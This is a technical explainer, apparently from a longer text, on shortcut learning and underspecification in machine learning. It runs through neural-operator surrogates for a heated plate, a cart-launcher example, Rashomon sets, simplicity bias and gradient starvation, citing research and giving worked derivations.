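# Shortcut learning in models trained only on inputs and outputs, and why it produces confident errors

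## What a model learns from when it sees only inputs and outputs

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model fits its training data with a rule that stops working when conditions change. The rule captures a real pattern in the data, so the model does well on its training cases and on new cases of the same kind, but the pattern isn't the relation the designers intended. Researchers have reported shortcuts in image recognition, language models, medical scans and factory sensor data. Training on only inputs and outputs allows many shortcuts because the data doesn't include the steps or the law that connect each input to its output.

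*Efficient Training of Deep Neural Operator Networks via Randomized Sampling* (2024) works with a heated square plate whose left edge is at temperature 1 and right edge at temperature 0, with insulation along the top and bottom. The conductivity varies across the plate, and the temperatures have settled. The researchers generated 5,500 pairs, each with a random conductivity field and the matching temperature field. Each field is a 32 by 32 grid, so each pair contains 1,024 conductivities and 1,024 temperatures.

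Such a record leaves out most of the physics, including the partial differential equation (PDE), which relates a field's rates of change in space and time. The PDE for this plate is −∇·(a∇u) = 0, where a is the conductivity and u the temperature. It means that as much heat flows into every small patch as flows out of it. The record also leaves out the reasons for the result. A spot may be warm because a badly conducting strip to its right keeps the heat from leaving, but the record contains only a number at that spot.

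The intermediate states are missing too. Some solvers reach a settled state by stepping through time. *CoDBench* (2023), a comparison of data-driven models, describes one for fluid seeping through a porous material, a problem whose equation has the same form as the plate's. The solver starts from a random state and steps forward until nothing changes. *PDEBENCH* (Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, 2022) offers 10,000 cases of this flow problem with no time axis, though its shallow-water data keep 100 time steps per run. Leaving out the intermediate states probably matters more than it seems to, because each point changes from one small step to the next according to its immediate surroundings, which makes the local law fairly easy to infer. The final field depends on the whole plate at once, and the model has to work out that dependence from examples.

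People who know the equation behind their data may still train a model without it to save computation. *Operator Learning* (Subedi and Tewari, 2025) explains that a conventional solver starts from scratch for every new input, which takes a lot of computation when an engineer wants to try many designs. A surrogate is a fast learned replacement for such a simulation. One popular type is the neural operator, a network that maps the coefficients or starting conditions of a partial differential equation (PDE) to its solution. In the usual procedure, described in *NOWS* (2025), researchers sample a coefficient field, solve the PDE numerically, and train the network to reproduce the solution.

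*Extending Fourier Neural Operators for Modeling Parameterized and Coupled PDEs* (2026) formulates training as finding the parameters Θ that minimise Σ L(G(aᵢ; Θ), uᵢ), where G is the network, aᵢ and uᵢ are the input and solution of run i, and L measures the error. The sum has no term for heat balance, so a network that gets the same answers in some other way has the same loss. Some neural operators are trained with an extra penalty for violating physical constraints. But purely data-driven training is common when explicit knowledge of the PDE is unavailable, as *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) notes, and Subedi and Tewari point out that the same methods can model experimental data for which nobody has an equation.

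### Where the training cases come from

The training distribution is the random process that produces the training cases. For the plate, it produces conductivity fields whose logarithm has mean zero and variance 1 and stays similar over distances of roughly a tenth of the plate's width. Every plate in the data therefore has patches of higher and lower conductivity of about that size.

An independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test uses new cases generated the same way as the training cases. The researchers ran one with 500 plates. Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are generated differently, for example with patches a fifth of the size. Subedi and Tewari describe OOD tests in which the input functions are rougher than the training functions or take extreme values more often.

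Confidence is the certainty reported with a prediction, such as a probability next to a label or an error band around a temperature. Calibration is how well that certainty matches how often the predictions are right. If a surrogate gives 90% bands, about nine in ten should contain the true temperature. If the bands are 0.02 wide and the true values are often 0.2 away, the surrogate is making confident errors. Calibration depends on the data distribution as well as the model. Bands that fit the 500 test plates perfectly may be far too narrow for plates with a finer grain, and no i.i.d. test would reveal this.

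### Stars, moons and four levels of rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) largely gave the term "shortcut learning" its present meaning. The problem is older, and earlier names for it include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reacting to the questioners' faces.

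In a toy experiment, researchers trained a small, fully connected three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its performance fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape.

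At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. The training pictures don't favour any of these rules over the others, which is called underspecification. Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort all possible rules into four levels by which tests they pass.

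| Rule | Training data | i.i.d. test | OOD test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting solution | passes | fails | fails | Memorise every training picture |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | Go by location |
| Intended rule | passes | passes | passes | Go by shape |

Passing an OOD test in the last column rules out only the shortcuts that fail on that test. For example, a test that moves the stars and moons catches the location rule, but a network that counts white pixels would still pass. A test with random sizes would catch that network.

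A person also has to specify which rule is intended. People can disagree about whether shape defines a star in an image, but physical surrogates have an advantage over image classifiers because the PDE determines the correct temperature for every plate, including plates that nobody has simulated yet.

The table also shows how shortcuts differ from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training cases, so it does badly on a held-out i.i.d. test. A shortcut uses a pattern found throughout the distribution, including the held-out cases, so a model that relies on it can still do well on that test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's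 pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Data leakage is a different fault, in which information from the test cases or from the answers gets into training. For example, two nearly identical snapshots of one simulation may end up one in the training set and the other in the test set. The test score is then misleading even as a measure of performance on fresh data of the same kind. With a shortcut, the i.i.d. score correctly measures performance on such data, and the mistake is expecting the same score elsewhere. The two faults can overlap. If an input file contains a quantity that is available only after the solver has finished, that is leakage, and the model may well use it as a cue.

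### How the definition has moved since 2020

Most later work stays close to this usage. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes shortcuts as spurious rules that hold within the training distribution but fail to generalise to real-world scenarios. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), emphasises the intended task and describes a shortcut as a model's reliance on features irrelevant to it. Relying on the water behind a bird is a shortcut if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their features, though the water would be proper evidence for classifying by habitat.

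The field has no single formal definition of a shortcut, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) complain in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They find that some researchers define shortcuts by their failure when the data distribution changes, others by their lack of a causal link to the result, and others by how easily tiny adversarial changes to the input disrupt them.

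The choice of definition matters for simulation data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must carry information about the result beyond what the core part carries during training, and none during deployment. Taken literally, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, where the network used location even though shape alone determines the label and location adds no information. It also excludes the plate example, because the conductivity field completely determines the temperatures and no cue could add information. For data from a deterministic solver, the definition by Geirhos and colleagues works better, because it depends only on which rule the model learned and where that rule fails.

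### Support gaps and correlation shifts

Out-of-distribution cases come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. One is a support gap, where the input lies in a region with no training data, such as a plate with conductivities far above any in the training set. *From Theory to Application* (2025), an introduction to neural operators, warns that significant errors can arise when inputs have larger magnitudes or higher frequencies than the training data.

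In a correlation shift, each feature looks ordinary, but the link between the cue and the result has changed. The 2024 survey mentions models that predicted product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing from sensor data and relied on production speed when they should have relied on the applied force. If the factory rescheduled its work, speeds and forces could both stay within their usual ranges, but the speeds that used to go with good parts might no longer do so. A check for unusual sensor readings would then find nothing wrong, even though the predictions would be inaccurate.

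Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put a similar distinction into formulas. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, z a feature that does not cause the result, and y the result. Their two quantities are:

- Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, taken over values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions.
- Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, taken over values of z that occur in both, with the sum running over all results y.

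Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives rare feature values little weight. Ye and colleagues compared training methods meant to improve OOD performance and found that most beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. This is a good practical reason to distinguish between them.

Diversity shift is narrower than a support gap because it covers only features that don't cause the result. Ye and colleagues assume that the causal features take the same values in training and testing, but in physics that assumption often fails. For example, a plate's conductivity affects its temperature, and an engineer may well want to know about a plate more conductive than any in the data.

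An error under a correlation shift suggests that the model learned a shortcut, because a model that followed the intended rule would have had little reason to fail. In a support gap, the model might instead have failed because it had no relevant training examples.

### What counts as evidence for a shortcut

The best evidence comes from naming a cue and then changing it. In the stars and moons example, moving the shapes was enough to ruin the predictions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same method to robot policies that follow language instructions using camera images. In training, task A tends to appear with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B. The test swaps the cues, so the robot gets, for example, the instruction for task A with cue B. The measure is the percentage of all out-of-distribution episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.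 This is stricter than counting failures, because a robot that goes for the right object and drops it has failed without taking a shortcut.

Inferring a heuristic from a model's behaviour without isolating the cue gives weaker evidence. Geirhos and colleagues describe image networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. The networks must be responding to something in the pattern, and the researchers suggest a curved body or strings, with a question mark after each. The networks very plausibly use some heuristic, but identifying it would require testing the cues separately, for example by removing the curves and keeping the strings.

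A drop in accuracy on OOD data is even weaker evidence, and doesn't prove a shortcut on its own. The 2024 survey calls shortcuts *potential* sources of such a drop. A surrogate that does badly on fine-grained plates may have learned a rule that only works for coarse patches, or the network may be too small to represent the finer detail, or the 32-by-32 grid may be too coarse to show it.

Li and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a shortcut feature exists whenever a core feature exists and the model's accuracy on new data is above zero but below 100%. Finding that such a model has a shortcut therefore gives an engineer no information beyond its error rate. It is more useful to know which cue the model relies on, but an engineer can't determine that from a drop in accuracy.

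## Why input-output data leave the rule undetermined

Training data can't settle which cue a model should rely on if several rules fit the data equally well. One way to describe the problem is to collect every rule that fits well enough. For a class F of candidate rules and a tolerance ε, this set is

{ f in F : training error of f ≤ lowest training error in F + ε }

Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses this definition. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) instead compares errors on test data with those of a satisfactory reference model, and lets the choice of ε depend on the application.

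Rules that give the same outputs on every training input have the same training loss. If they also agree on every input the training distribution can produce, an i.i.d. test can't tell them apart either. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) distinguish situations that haven't come up yet from situations that never will. A bigger test set eventually reveals errors on rare inputs, but never on inputs that the data-generating process doesn't produce.

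A large Rashomon set is a problem when its rules produce the same outputs on the data but different outputs on an input that somebody cares about. A set can also be large and harmless, because a huge number of weight settings can implement the same rule. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs.

### A launcher that ties speed to mass

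Suppose a laboratory wants a model to learn the kinetic energy of a cart, E = ½mv², from records of mass m, speed v and energy E. A quirk in the launcher makes every cart leave at v = 2m, so a 1 kg cart travels at 2 m/s and a 3 kg cart at 6 m/s. Substituting 2m for v turns the formula into 2m³, and substituting v/2 for m turns it into v³/4.

| Rule | m = 1, v = 2 (training) | m = 3, v = 6 (training) | m = 2, v = 1 (new) |
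|---|---|---|---|
| ½mv² | 2 | 54 | 1 |
| 2m³ | 2 | 54 | 16 |
| v³/4 | 2 | 54 | 0.25 |

All three rules have zero error in training and on any number of fresh runs from the same launcher, and so do infinitely many others. The formula 2^(1−b) · m^(3−b) · v^b fits every run for any value of b, and b = 2, 0 and 3 give the three rules in the table. For the new cart it predicts 2^(4−2b), which can be any positive number. The training runs therefore give no information about this cart's energy unless someone adds an assumption.

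If the training masses ran from 0.5 to 3 kg, and the speeds therefore from 1 to 6 m/s, the new cart's mass and speed are each within the training range, but their combination is new. The case is a correlation shift when the features are considered separately and a support gap when they are considered together.

### Collinear inputs and the null space

Linear models make the ambiguity easy to calculate. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per run and one column per feature, and let w be the model's weights, so that its predictions are Xw. The columns are collinear if some weighted sum of them is zero in every row. In that case there is a nonzero vector n with Xn = 0, and all such vectors together make up the null space of X. For any number α,

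X(w + αn) = Xw + αXn = Xw

so adding αn to the weights changes no training prediction. For a new input x, the prediction changes by α(x·n), which is zero only if x follows the same pattern as the training inputs.

With the launcher, n = (2, −1), because 2m − v = 0 in every run. Suppose the model only has to report the speed, so the intended weights are 0 for mass and 1 for speed. Adding n gives weights of 2 and 0, so the model doubles the mass and ignores the speed. For the cart with m = 2 and v = 1, the intended weights give 1, the new ones give 4, and adding 10n instead of n gives 31.

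Having too few rows can also create a null space. A linear model of the heated plate described earlier would need 1,024 weights for each temperature it predicts, so 500 training plates would leave a null space of at least 524 dimensions. More plates would shrink it, but more launcher runs wouldn't shrink the launcher's null space, because every new row also has v = 2m.

In real data, input columns are more often nearly collinear than exactly collinear. Neighbouring points on the plate, for example, usually have similar conductivities. A linear fit could therefore put large weights of opposite sign on two neighbouring points and barely change its training error. On a plate with a finer grain, where neighbours differ more, those weights would cause large prediction errors.

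### What end results leave out

Recording only end results makes the problem worse, because different mechanisms can lead to the same result. While the plate warms up, its temperature follows c ∂u/∂t = ∇·(a∇u), where c is the heat capacity per unit volume. Once the temperatures settle, the left side is zero and c drops out. Two plates with the same conductivity a but different heat capacities therefore settle at the same temperatures, although one takes longer.

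This ambiguity is harmless if an engineer only wants the plate's settled temperatures. If the engineer wants to know how hot a corner is after ten seconds, no number of settled temperature fields will help, but a few timed snapshots of the plate warming up would distinguish the candidate rules.

Intermediate records don't always distinguish between rules that fit the same inputs and outputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, gives an example from epidemiology. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average length of an infection in days. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so even a complete daily record of that number during this period determines only the difference between β and 1/D.

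For example, in a simple epidemic model, a transmission rate of β = 0.3 per day with an infectious period of D = 10 days and a rate of β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give early growth of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak when D = 10, and about 15% when D = 5. Daily counts of recoveries would distinguish the two outbreaks early, because a tenth of the infected people recover each day in the first and a fifth in the second. Intermediate records help if they include a quantity that differs between the candidate mechanisms.

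For the launcher, only records where v differs from 2m help determine the rule. A log of a cart coasting at constant speed doesn't help, because it repeats the same masses and speeds. Recording v² as an intermediate step would not help either, because a model could compute it as 4m² and be right every time. A log of the cart accelerating from rest, with its energy at each moment, would help a lot, because the cart passes through speeds below 2m.

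### Why a better learning method can't fill the gap

The no-free-lunch theorems limit what any learning method can achieve from data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight possible kinds, and a learning method has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible answers. Whatever the method predicts, it gets both bowls right under one answer, one right under two answers, and neither right under the last. If all four answers are equally likely, every method is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

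In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) applies his theorems to cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible problems, picking the method that does worst on that data works just as well.

If the theorems are meant to describe real learning, their weak point is that they average over all possible problems. When every labelling is equally probable, the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this equal weighting an assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert uses it as a tool for proving other results and doesn't defend it as a description of the world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal bias towards problems with short descriptions. This bias is reasonable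 for physics, where many laws are short, but it doesn't help with the launcher, because 2m³ is at least as short as ½mv².

A method that works from data alone needs an inductive bias, meaning a preference among rules that fit the data equally well. A physicist would reject 2m³ as a formula for kinetic energy because mass cubed doesn't have units of energy, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. A network trained only on numbers also has an inductive bias, but nobody chose it with kinetic energy in mind.

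Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a related limit without averaging over all possible problems. They measure error by how often a model wrongly predicts the result of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the system. For any learner that only observes, at least one rule that fits the data gives it an expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between any two such rules, because one answer can't be close to two distant ones. If the new cart's energy could be 1 or 16, the safest guess is 8.5, which is off by 7.5 either way. This is a worst case, so a learner whose bias happens to suit the true rule can still have no error, though it can't establish that from the data.

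### Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues did the best-known experiments on how much this matters in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. To find such models, they trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training cases. They confirmed that the models did equally well on the usual test, then gave them stress tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) summarises the three kinds: checking subgroups of the data separately, testing on a shifted distribution, and changing specific parts of an input to see whether the output changes as it should.

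*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. The copies had practically the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. On some tests using blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted versions, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more. That ratio makes the variation sound larger than it was, because the spread on ordinary photographs was tiny. Still, the usual test score couldn't identify the robust copies, and a copy that did well on one kind of corruption didn't necessarily do well on another.

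The same thing happened in other fields. The seed affected how well models for detecting eye disease worked with a new type of camera, and how accurately skin-disease models handled different skin types. Across 100 fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT, it affected how strongly the models relied on links between gender and occupation. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 genetic risk scores from nearly collinear genetic variants, a real case of the null-space problem. The choice of variants affected how well the scores carried over to other patient populations.

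Changing the seed probably reveals only part of the Rashomon set. All 50 copies have the same architecture and training method, so they may share a shortcut and agree with each other when they're wrong. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) gives some evidence that reruns miss much of the set. Its method deliberately searches for accurate models that work differently. On METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, it found three models whose lists of important genes shared none with the lists from ten ordinary training runs.

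Other recent work deals with the consequences. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical model of false claims in medical imaging. In its simulations, researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another, though the work is preliminary. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reduce the disagreement between equally accurate models while keeping accuracy competitive, partly by using validation data to correct local biases. Their approach couldn't help with the launcher, because the validation runs would also have v = 2m.

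### Whether more data solves the problem

This problem sometimes, but not always, comes from having too little data. More plates shrink a null space that exists only because there were fewer plates than weights, and a larger sample exposes rules that fail on rare inputs. But D'Amour and Heller describe larger image models that had learned from 300 million images before fine-tuning, and changing the fine-tuning seed still produced a similar pattern of variation. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that opportunities for shortcuts remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

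Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the objection with pictures of three coloured handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, the correct label depends on the left of the other two digits, and otherwise it depends on the right. The label is 1 if that digit is at least 5. In the training pictures, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a rule based on colour gave the same labels as the intended rule based on shape. Networks trained on up to 60,000 such pictures made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers changed a single digit or its colour, the networks disagreed with the intended rule 26% of the time, as often as the colour rule does. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour, so that the training data included exceptions to the pattern, the error fell as the training set grew, down to 3%.

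Whether new data will include exceptions depends on where the correlation came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. The launcher's v = 2m comes from sampling, and using a different launcher would remove it. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a larger random sample of photographs would keep that correlation, but it would also include more of the rare waterbirds on dry land, which the model can learn from.

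Climate simulations also provide evidence that more varied training data can help even when the amount of data stays the same. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to replace the part of a climate model that handles small-scale processes such as convection. They trained 330 networks on one climate and another 330 on three climates, with about the same total number of samples. The two groups had practically the same error on held-out data from the original climate. But when the networks ran inside the climate model, only 43% of the single-climate networks completed a simulated year without crashing, compared with 70% of the three-climate networks. Among the runs that finished, the three-climate networks also had a slightly lower median temperature error.

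The simulated year had the original climate, so the benefit didn't come from testing in a warmer or colder one. A plausible explanation is that small errors push the simulation into states that the single-climate data didn't cover. The held-out error was still somewhat informative, since its rank correlation with the temperature error inside the climate model was between 0.31 and 0.86 within each of the nine setups that Lin and colleagues tried. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the seed.

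When several rules fit the existing data, the most useful new data come from cases where those rules predict different outcomes. Khanzadeh and colleagues describe a procedure that repeatedly picks an intervention on which the remaining candidate rules disagree, observes the outcome, and discards the rules that predicted it incorrectly. The procedure works only if the true rule is among the initial candidates.

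For the launcher, a single run at m = 2 and v = 1 would eliminate both 2m³ and v³/4, which a million ordinary runs couldn't do. But the rule ½mv² + (v − 2m)(v − 1) would still fit both the old runs and the new one. At m = 1 and v = 4 it gives 14, while the true energy is 8, so the laboratory would need runs spread across all the masses and speeds it cares about.

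## Why training settles on the easier rule

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which one the model learns. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. This often leads to a rule that depends on a cue, because the cue is easier to learn. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

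### A cue with larger numbers

Suppose the intended rule is y = x₁, and a second input, x₂, happens to equal 3x₁ in every training case. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training minimises half the average squared error. On the training data the prediction is (w₁ + 3w₂)x₁, so the loss is

L = ½s(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²

where s is the average of x₁². Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The slopes that gradient descent follows are

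∂L/∂w₁ = s(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)

∂L/∂w₂ = 3s(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)

The second slope is always three times the first, because the values of x₂ are three times those of x₁. Each step therefore changes w₂ three times as much as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ stays equal to 3w₁ throughout training. Substituting this into w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 gives 10w₁ = 1, so training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3.

For a training case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the model predicts 1, with 0.1 coming from x₁ and 0.9 from the cue, x₂. If x₂ drops to 0 while x₁ stays at 1, the model predicts 0.1 instead of 1.

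| Rule | Weights | Norm | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue only | (0, 0.333) | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from zero | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.316 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of all the weights that fit the data, gradient descent found the ones with the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), which measures the overall size of the weights. The weights that fit perfectly form a straight line. Gradient descent started from zero and moved at right angles to that line, which is the shortest path to it. The intended rule needs weights with a norm about three times as large.

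If the cue, x₂, equals k times x₁, it contributes k²/(1 + k²) of the prediction. Recording x₂ in a unit ten times as large would reduce k from 3 to 0.3 and cut the cue's share from 90% to about 8%, although the data would contain the same information. A common precaution is to rescale both inputs to the same spread, but this gives k = 1 and a share of 50%, so the model would still be wrong by half when the cue disappears.

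The result also depends on the initial weights. Training that starts from (0.5, 0) ends at (0.55, 0.15), where the cue's share is 45%. Training that starts from small random weights ends close to (0.1, 0.3), and training from zero gives a first weight of 0.1 every time.

Once the error is zero, both slopes are zero, so more training doesn't help. Exceptions in the data help, but slowly. Suppose x₁ is always 1 or −1, and x₂ is 0 in one training case out of 100. Then only the intended weights, (1, 0), fit every case. Gradient descent still gets close to (0.1, 0.3) first, and then moves towards (1, 0) about 1,100 times more slowly.

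This derivation covers linear models, and deep networks aren't linear in their weights, but there is some evidence that image networks behave similarly. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. A ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, correctly classified 94% of unaltered test images after training on unaltered images, but only 16% after training on the altered ones, where guessing would get 10%. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the network's weights had moved much less from their initial values with the altered images than with the unaltered ones. This fits the idea that training finds a solution near its starting point, but doesn't prove it for deep networks.

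### How a simple feature blocks a complex one

A rule can be easier without relying on larger input values. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one, because one class lies below a threshold and the other above it. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so the classifier needs four.

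Shah and colleagues created data with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network relied on, they replaced a feature's values with random ones from other cases. Randomizing all the slab features had no effect on the classifications, but randomizing the linear feature alone reduced accuracy to chance. When they removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of cases reached perfect accuracy, so the networks were capable of learning the slab features.

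The same thing happened with pictures of a handwritten digit above a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four common image networks classified the pictures by the digit alone, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the vehicles. This tendency to learn the simplest usable feature is called simplicity bias.

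The bias can reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In another dataset, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while the more complex features could give 100%. Small networks still relied on the linear feature alone and got about 95% on the test. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't fix this.

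Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The theorem assumes small initial weights and data consisting of one linear feature, one three-slab feature and noise. After a bounded number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. Their results for deeper networks are empirical. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

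Gradient starvation may explain why the complex features stay unlearned. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. The mechanism is easiest to follow in the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. With labels of +1 and −1 and a model output f(x), the margin of a training case is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the classification is right. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its slope is

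1 / (1 + e^m)

This slope determines how much a training case can still change the weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. If a simple feature quickly gives most cases a margin of 5, the training signal for every other feature shrinks by a factor of about 75. With squared error, as in the two-weight example, the signal disappears once the predictions are exact.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same training cases contain both. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is a good approximation only for extremely wide networks. It also assumes two classes, weak coupling and a small penalty on large weights.

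Their main demonstration uses two crescent-shaped groups of points. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them, using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Changing the optimiser, the architecture or the usual penalties on complexity didn't restore the curved boundary.

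Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, which stops a single feature from pushing the margins too high. On celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with gender and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%. On coloured digits whose link between colour and label was reversed from training, accuracy rose from 24% to 68%. The digit experiment is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so even an ideal learner would have used it.

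### Predictive features and available features

That problem is common in this research. A network may rely on a cue because the cue is easier to learn or because it is more accurate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the training label, from availability, how easily a network can extract the feature. In the two-weight example, both inputs predict the label perfectly, but x₂ is more available.

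They generated data with an intended feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a cue that was right less often. They could make the cue more available by multiplying its values. Their measure of reliance on the cue, computed on n test points that cover all combinations of the two features, is

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷᵢ·sign(cueᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ·sign(intendedᵢ)| )

where ŷᵢ is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier. Subtracting is important because the best classifier also uses the cue to some extent when it adds information.

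Networks relied on a cue more than the best classifier did when the cue was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large as the intended feature, and deeper networks had a larger bias. Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle covered four times the area, a ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle's colour even when the square's colour was more reliable. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds, or removing its colour, made networks better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

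They also derive a formula for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a·μ, where a is how much the feature is amplified and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so amplifying the less predictive feature by a factor of just over 1.23 would make the network more sensitive to it. That threshold probably doesn't carry over exactly to real networks, because the derivation assumes tightly clustered data and replaces part of the network's mathematics with a quadratic approximation.

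Under the same theory, linear networks have no availability bias. This only seems to contradict the two-weight example, where x₂ is an exact multiple of x₁ and the data therefore can't distinguish between them. Hermann and colleagues use data in which the two features vary separately, and they also define reliance differently.

### Why exceptions don't always remove the cue

Two studies of linear classifiers explain why exceptions to the cue's pattern often don't solve the problem, though in principle they should. Both use the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training case a margin of at least 1. It is the classification counterpart of the smallest-norm solution. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches this classifier's boundary.

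In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start with a case where exceptions to a cue are enough to keep a classifier from using it. The intended input always equals the label, and the cue equals the label 90% of the time. The maximum-margin classifier then gives the cue no weight. They ask why networks trained on real images still rely on backgrounds when the object's shape determines the label.

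One reason is a geometric skew. In image data, the weights needed to separate the classes by shape get larger as the number of images grows. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, a classifier can use the background for these typical pictures and needs shape only for the few exceptions. This takes smaller weights than using shape for everything. Let R be the norm needed to classify the exceptions by shape, divided by the norm needed to classify all the images by shape. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w satisfies

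1 − 2√R ≤ w ≤ 1/R − 1

For example, if R = 0.01, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers every typical picture's margin by at least 1.6, so a picture with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If R = 1, the cue's weight is zero.

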